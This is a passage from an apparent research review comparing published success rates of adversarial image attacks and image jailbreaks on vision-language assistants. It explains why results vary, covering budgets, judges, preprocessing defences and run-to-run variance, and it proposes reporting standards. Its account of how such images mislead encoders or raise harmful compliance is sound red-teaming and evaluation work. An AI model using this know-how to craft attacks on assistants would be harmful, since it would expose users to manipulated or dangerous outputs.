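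Researchers who already have verdicts from several judges can use them to decide which answers people should read. In the AdvBench experiment, labelling only the 112 answers on which the judges disagreed and the 10 that all of them accepted, 12% of the total, would have found at least 45 of the 48 real successes. For SPARK's baseline attack, the two judges must have disagreed on at least 587 of the 6,000 captions from the first set of images. Labelling a sample of those would show which judge is more accurate near the cut-off. To find errors that both judges make, people would also have to label a random sample of the captions on which the judges agree.

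## Comparisons across studies: why reported robustness varies so widely

Published results on adversarial images can seem to contradict each other. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) built images that made open VLMs comply with harmful requests, but the images hardly ever worked on other VLMs. A year later, Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack changed GPT-4o's descriptions in 95% of attempts. Both results can be right, because the studies have little in common beyond using transfer attacks.

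### Eight results side by side

The table lists eight published results from lowest to highest. A pair is a photograph and the target image that the attacker wants the model to describe instead.

| Model (study) | Access | Budget | Altered images | Question asked | Success criterion | Judge | Attempts per goal | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with FARE-4 encoder (Schlarmann and colleagues) | white-box | 4/255 | one per photograph and target text | caption | exact target text | string search | 1 | 150 | 0% |
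| Four small open VLMs (Liu and Lao) | partly white-box | 16/255 | one for 15 questions | harmless questions | exact or nearly exact phrase | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 6,615 | 0.03% |
| GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack (Zhao and colleagues) | transfer | 4/255 | one per pair | description | GPTScore, cut-off 0.3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 100 | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack (Zhao and colleagues) | transfer | 16/255 | one per pair | description | GPTScore, cut-off 0.3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 100 | 40% |
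| Later version of the attacked open VLM (Schaeffer and colleagues) | transfer | none in the stated objective | one for all requests | harmful requests | harmful and useful answer | Claude 3 Opus | average score | one VLM | about 40% (about 30% with no attack) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack (Zhao and colleagues) | transfer | 16/255 | one per pair | description | GPTScore, cut-off 0.3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 100 | 85% |
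| GPT-4o, M-Attack (Li and colleagues) | transfer | 16/255 | one per pair | description | GPTScore, cut-off 0.3 | language model | 1 | 100 | 95% |
| LLaVA with original encoder (Schlarmann and colleagues) | white-box | 4/255 | one per photograph and target text | caption | exact target text | string search | 1 | 150 | 100% |

For the two LLaVA rows, Schlarmann and colleagues ran the same attack on both versions of the model and scored it with the same string search, so the change of encoder alone explains the fall from 100% to 0%. The two Astra rows describe the same model and differ only in the budget, so the gap between 4% and 40% comes from how the model was tested. A reader who saw only the 4% would get a very different impression of the model.

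The comparison between Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is nearly as well controlled. Both were tested with M-Attack at 16/255, and the same judge scored their answers. The attack's step size was 1.0 for Astra and 0.75 for Claude, but this probably matters little, since step sizes from 0.5 to 1.275 gave rates between 35% and 37% on Astra. Each assistant also wrote its own reference description of the target, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 seems much easier to mislead with these images.

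Most other pairs of rows differ in several columns at once. Liu and Lao's 0.03% and the 95% on GPT-4o were measured with the same budget, but we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to the models and how much is due to the test.

Two rows show a result of about 40%, but the results mean quite different things. The open VLM already scored about 30% with no attack, so the altered image added only about ten points. On Astra, three versions of the older AttackVLM method succeeded on 0% to 2% of pairs, so M-Attack probably caused nearly all of the 40%. Schaeffer and colleagues also score how harmful and useful the answers are, whereas the Astra figure is the share of pairs that passed a cut-off.

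Attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible their changes are. In a small study by Zhao and colleagues, ten people each looked at 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks with a budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack but 30% of those from M-Attack. AnyAttack makes a larger average change per pixel, which the budget doesn't directly limit.

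### Image jailbreaks and changed captions

Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from the Prismatic family, whose members combine different vision encoders, language models and training data, so they could test which similarities between two VLMs help an attack transfer. They optimised a single image to make harmful answers more probable across a set of harmful requests, then tested it on other requests.

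The images always jailbroke the VLM they were built for, usually within 500 optimisation steps, whether or not its language model had had safety training. One image could also jailbreak eight VLMs at once, in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one. But it failed on every VLM outside the eight, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with one of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred only between closely related VLMs. In one experiment, four VLMs were trained from identical weights on overlapping data. The first scored about 87.5% when attacked with an image built for it, and the same image raised the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. When the researchers built one image to attack eight VLMs closely related to a ninth, it worked almost as well on the ninth as on those eight. They stress that they don't claim transferable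 image jailbreaks are impossible.

This study differs from M-Attack in its success criterion, its use of one image for all requests, its judge and the models tested. The success criterion seems more important than the need for a universal image, because it changes what the attacker has to control. The need for a universal image probably isn't the main obstacle, since the universal images worked on all the attacked VLMs.

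To change a description, an attacker only has to mislead the vision encoder. The rest of the model then receives features close to those of an ordinary picture of the target, which it describes as usual. A jailbreak image, by contrast, has to make the language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, which no ordinary photograph does.

One of the failed transfers supports this explanation. Some Prismatic VLMs have their connector and language model trained together from the start (one-stage), while others have the connector trained alone first (two-stage). As Schaeffer and colleagues describe them, neither procedure changes the vision encoder. Two VLMs that started from identical weights should therefore have represented the jailbreak image identically up to the connector, yet an image built for the one-stage VLM had no effect on the two-stage VLM. The image's effect on the one-stage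 VLM must have depended on the later parts of the model, which differ far more between VLMs than their vision encoders do.

The criterion for a successful attack also matters in jailbreak studies. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss earlier work by Qi and colleagues, in which adversarial images made models they weren't designed to attack give more toxic answers but didn't fully jailbreak them. A study that counted any rise in toxicity as success would have reported that the attack transferred.

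Later results fit the same account. M-Attack-V2's high success rates on current assistants again count changed descriptions. Malik and colleagues found that VLMs with robust vision encoders produced much less toxic text under white-box image jailbreaks, although nobody had trained them against jailbreaks. Jailbreak images can therefore also work through the encoder, at least when the attacker has the weights. Cui and colleagues' 82% compliance rate on GPT-4o comes from requests that combine pictures and text, so it doesn't show that a single universal image transfers.

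None of these experiments varies only one column of the table at a time. A direct test would use the same models and budget for both goals, and build each kind of image once per goal and once for all goals together.

### M-Attack on successive generations of assistants

Between 2025 and October 2026, M-Attack's success rate fell sharply on OpenAI's models but rose on Anthropic's. All rates below are for 100 pairs at 16/255, with a cut-off of 0.3.

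| Developer | Earlier models | Models in the October 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-4.5 95%, o1 94%, GPT-5 98% | GPT-6 Astra 40% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37%, Claude 4 8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 85% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 88% |

Much of the test was the same for GPT-4o and Astra. The photographs come from the same 2017 competition collection, and the attack ran for 300 steps in both years. The average size of the perturbations is also identical to three decimal places, so the altered images may well be the same.

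In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the drop from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on Astra coincides with a change in both the judge and the model settings. GPT-4o scored the older models, including GPT-5, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored the newer ones, including Astra. The older models ran at temperature 0, and the newer ones used the default settings of their public interfaces.

A uniformly stricter judge can't explain the table, because it would have lowered the rates on Claude and Gemini too. But the judge could be stricter only with answers from GPT-6. The results on 1,000 pairs give a rough limit on how much this could matter. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o was 87% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 61% at 0.5, and its rate on Astra at 0.3 was 28%. Even if the new judge had failed every GPT-4o answer that the old one passed at 0.3 but not at 0.5, GPT-4o's rate would still have been 61%. That leaves 33 of the 59 points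 of difference between the two models unexplained.

Keyword matching also shows a drop. Answers matched at least one keyword on 82% of pairs for GPT-4o and 51% for Astra. They matched all the keywords on 13% of pairs for GPT-4o and 10% for Astra, a difference that chance could easily produce, although GPT-5 had reached 25%. M-Attack is much worse at moving the answers of OpenAI's newest model roughly towards the target than it was with GPT-4o, but complete matches were rare for both.

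A newer attack, M-Attack-V2, narrows the gap, succeeding on 99% of pairs for GPT-4o and 60% for Astra. When Zhao and colleagues added a small VLM and another kind of vision encoder to the surrogates, the rate on Astra rose to 73%. M-Attack's 40% success rate on Astra is therefore partly due to surrogates that match it poorly.

Li and colleagues also published their altered images, so a developer could in principle train a model on them. Nothing in these results suggests that OpenAI did, and FOA-Attack, a later attack, also reached only 44% on Astra. More than half of M-Attack's drop probably occurred because the assistant is harder to mislead with this kind of image. Outsiders can't tell whether the change came from the model's training, from the processing of images before they reach the model, or from a separate filter.

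### Processing before the model receives the image

An attacker controls the pixels of the uploaded file, but the assistant may resize or compress the picture before its vision encoder receives it. Resizing can remove part of a perturbation. If four neighbouring pixels change by +16, −16, +16 and −16, shrinking the picture to half its width and height averages them, and the change disappears. A change of +16 in all four would survive in full. Li and colleagues worked with images of 224 by 224 pixels. M-Attack repeatedly crops and enlarges parts of the image during optimisation, which probably makes its perturbations less sensitive to scale.

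Zhao and colleagues measured how two other kinds of processing affect M-Attack-V2. One was JPEG compression at quality 75. The other was DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct a clean version. The table shows success rates at 16/255.

| Model | No processing | JPEG | Light DiffPure | Strong DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
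| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 72% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 68% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 82% | 56% | 8% |

JPEG compression had little effect except on Gemini. DiffPure at a strong setting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 99% to 7% without changing the model, a difference almost as large as the whole range of published results. At that strength, DiffPure comes close to generating a new picture, so it may also remove fine details that a user needs. The attack also wasn't designed to get around DiffPure, so the true risk may be well above 7%.

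### Question wording and model settings

The question determines how long the answer is, and longer answers are more likely to match a keyword by accident. AttackVLM failed almost completely on both GPT-4o and Astra as measured by GPTScore, but the models' answers still matched at least one keyword on 7% to 9% of pairs for GPT-4o and 13% or 14% for Astra. Longer descriptions or a more lenient keyword judge could explain Astra's higher rate. Either way, some of M-Attack's 51% on Astra is probably coincidence.

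Answer length can also affect how a judge decides whether an answer is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that measured success rates fall as the tested model writes more tokens. They suggest that judge error may be the reason. Two studies that use the same question but allow answers of different lengths could therefore report different rates. Rewording the question can change answers even without an attack, as it did in the pathology test.

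Reasoning settings seem to matter less. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5 was 98% at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 93% at high. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture, sometimes described a suspicious area in an altered image and inspected it, but its final answer still matched the target. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against o3 98% of the time on 100 pairs.

### Changes between runs and model versions

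Companies can update an assistant without changing its name. Zhao and colleagues warn that their success rates may shift for this reason, and their own results vary considerably. They report several runs of M-Attack-V2 at what appear to be the same settings:

| Experiment | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 60% | 76% |
| Test of step sizes | 69% | 72% |
| Test of budgets | 68% | 58% |

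Luna is clearly more vulnerable than Astra in the main comparison but less vulnerable in the test of budgets. Luna's results differ by 18 points between the two runs, which is more than chance would usually produce on 100 pairs, even if the runs had used different photographs. An update by OpenAI could explain this difference, but so could random sampling of the answers or newly generated altered images. Repeating the test with the same image files on the same day would show how much variation comes from sampling alone.

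This variation also affects conclusions about attacks. If a new attack beats an old one by ten points on Luna, the difference may be due only to the day each was run, unless the researchers tested both together.

### Easy photographs and easy targets

The same 100 pairs appear to have made several attacks look more effective than they are. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their comparison on 1,000 pairs that include the original 100, the rates for M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on five assistants were lower in 13 of 15 cases. M-Attack's rate on Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, fell from 88% to 72%. Li and colleagues had also found lower rates on a larger set in 2025.

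The 100 pairs were a random sample, which can be easier than average by chance. Later papers that reuse the sample repeat its bias, so 13 lower rates out of 15 are much weaker evidence than they would be if each came from a separate sample.

Success rates also depend on the type of image. On Claude 3.7, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 67% of the usual photographs, 73% of aerial images and 83% of chest X-rays. The older M-Attack succeeded on 48% of the aerial images and 31% of the X-rays, so the newer attack led by 25 points on aerial images and 52 on X-rays. Target images vary in difficulty too. Zhao and colleagues observed that successful attacks tended to have neat targets with the subject near the centre, so a study that chose only such targets would probably report a higher rate.

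### What a comparable report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for any study that compares attack success rates. Applied to images, they would require the following:

1. **Define what the rate measures.** The report should state whether success is untargeted, targeted or compliance, and give the attacker's access, the surrogates and the pixel budget.
2. **Compare quantities that support the claim.** A rate for one image per goal shouldn't stand beside a rate for one universal image as if both measured the same risk. The number of altered images and answers allowed per goal must match as well.
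3. **Check the test items.** Complying with a "harmful" request should really be harmful. In a caption test, the target should differ enough from the photograph that a correct description can't pass as a success.
4. **Report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.** If the error rates differ, the researchers should correct for them.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define success rates ambiguously, and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. They add that researchers often can't correct a comparison later without detailed records. For images, those records should include the altered files and every answer, since a published percentage isn't enough to rescore the answers under another criterion.

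The results above suggest several further entries for a study of images:

- the size and format of the uploaded file, and any known processing before the model receives it
- success rates at several budgets, because one budget can make the same model look almost immune or quite vulnerable
- the exact question and the limit on the answer's length
- the dated model version, the sampling and reasoning settings, and the days of testing
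- the method of choosing photographs and targets, with the result on a fresh sample
- success rates for unaltered photographs and for photographs with equally large random noise
- the variation between repeated runs on the same files.

A report of M-Attack on Astra might begin with the success rate of 40% on 100 pairs, at a perturbation limit of 16/255, and its 95% interval of 31% to 50%. If it also gave the judge (GPT-6.1 Sol), the cut-off (0.3), the reasoning effort (low) and the sampling settings (default), another team could attempt the same test. To interpret a different result, that team would also need the exact model version and the judge's error rates on Astra's answers.

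Developers who publish rates for image attacks on their own assistants should give the same information, because outsiders may be unable to repeat the test once the tested version is no longer available.

These requirements apply when people want to compare rates. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, can also be used just to show that a failure exists. One altered image that makes an assistant give a dangerous answer is worth reporting even without a success rate.

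### The risk of defences tuned to the standard

Developers can optimise for a fixed standard. If every report had to include M-Attack on the same 100 public pairs, a developer could train on those images or add a filter that recognises M-Attack's patterns. The success rate would fall, while a slightly different attack might work as well as before. On the 1,000 pairs, M-Attack succeeds against Astra 28% of the time and M-Attack-V2 succeeds 53% of the time, so a standard based on the older attack would already understate the risk.

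This is a good argument against relying on one fixed attack, but a much weaker one against fixed reporting rules, because a developer can't tell which perturbation to block from the stated budget, question and judge. Classifier research offers a partial solution to the problem with fixed attacks. RobustBench evaluates models with the fixed AutoAttack but accepts lower robustness results from stronger attacks.

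For VLMs, a similar arrangement could combine a fixed attack with an adaptive one. The fixed attack would make models easier to compare, and the adaptive attack would better show what a determined attacker could do. Results from adaptive attacks need a separate column because they are harder to compare, as one team may be more skilled or spend more time than another. Evaluators could also keep some photographs and targets private and replace them regularly. For a closed assistant, only the developer or an outside evaluator with access to the weights could run the white-box version.
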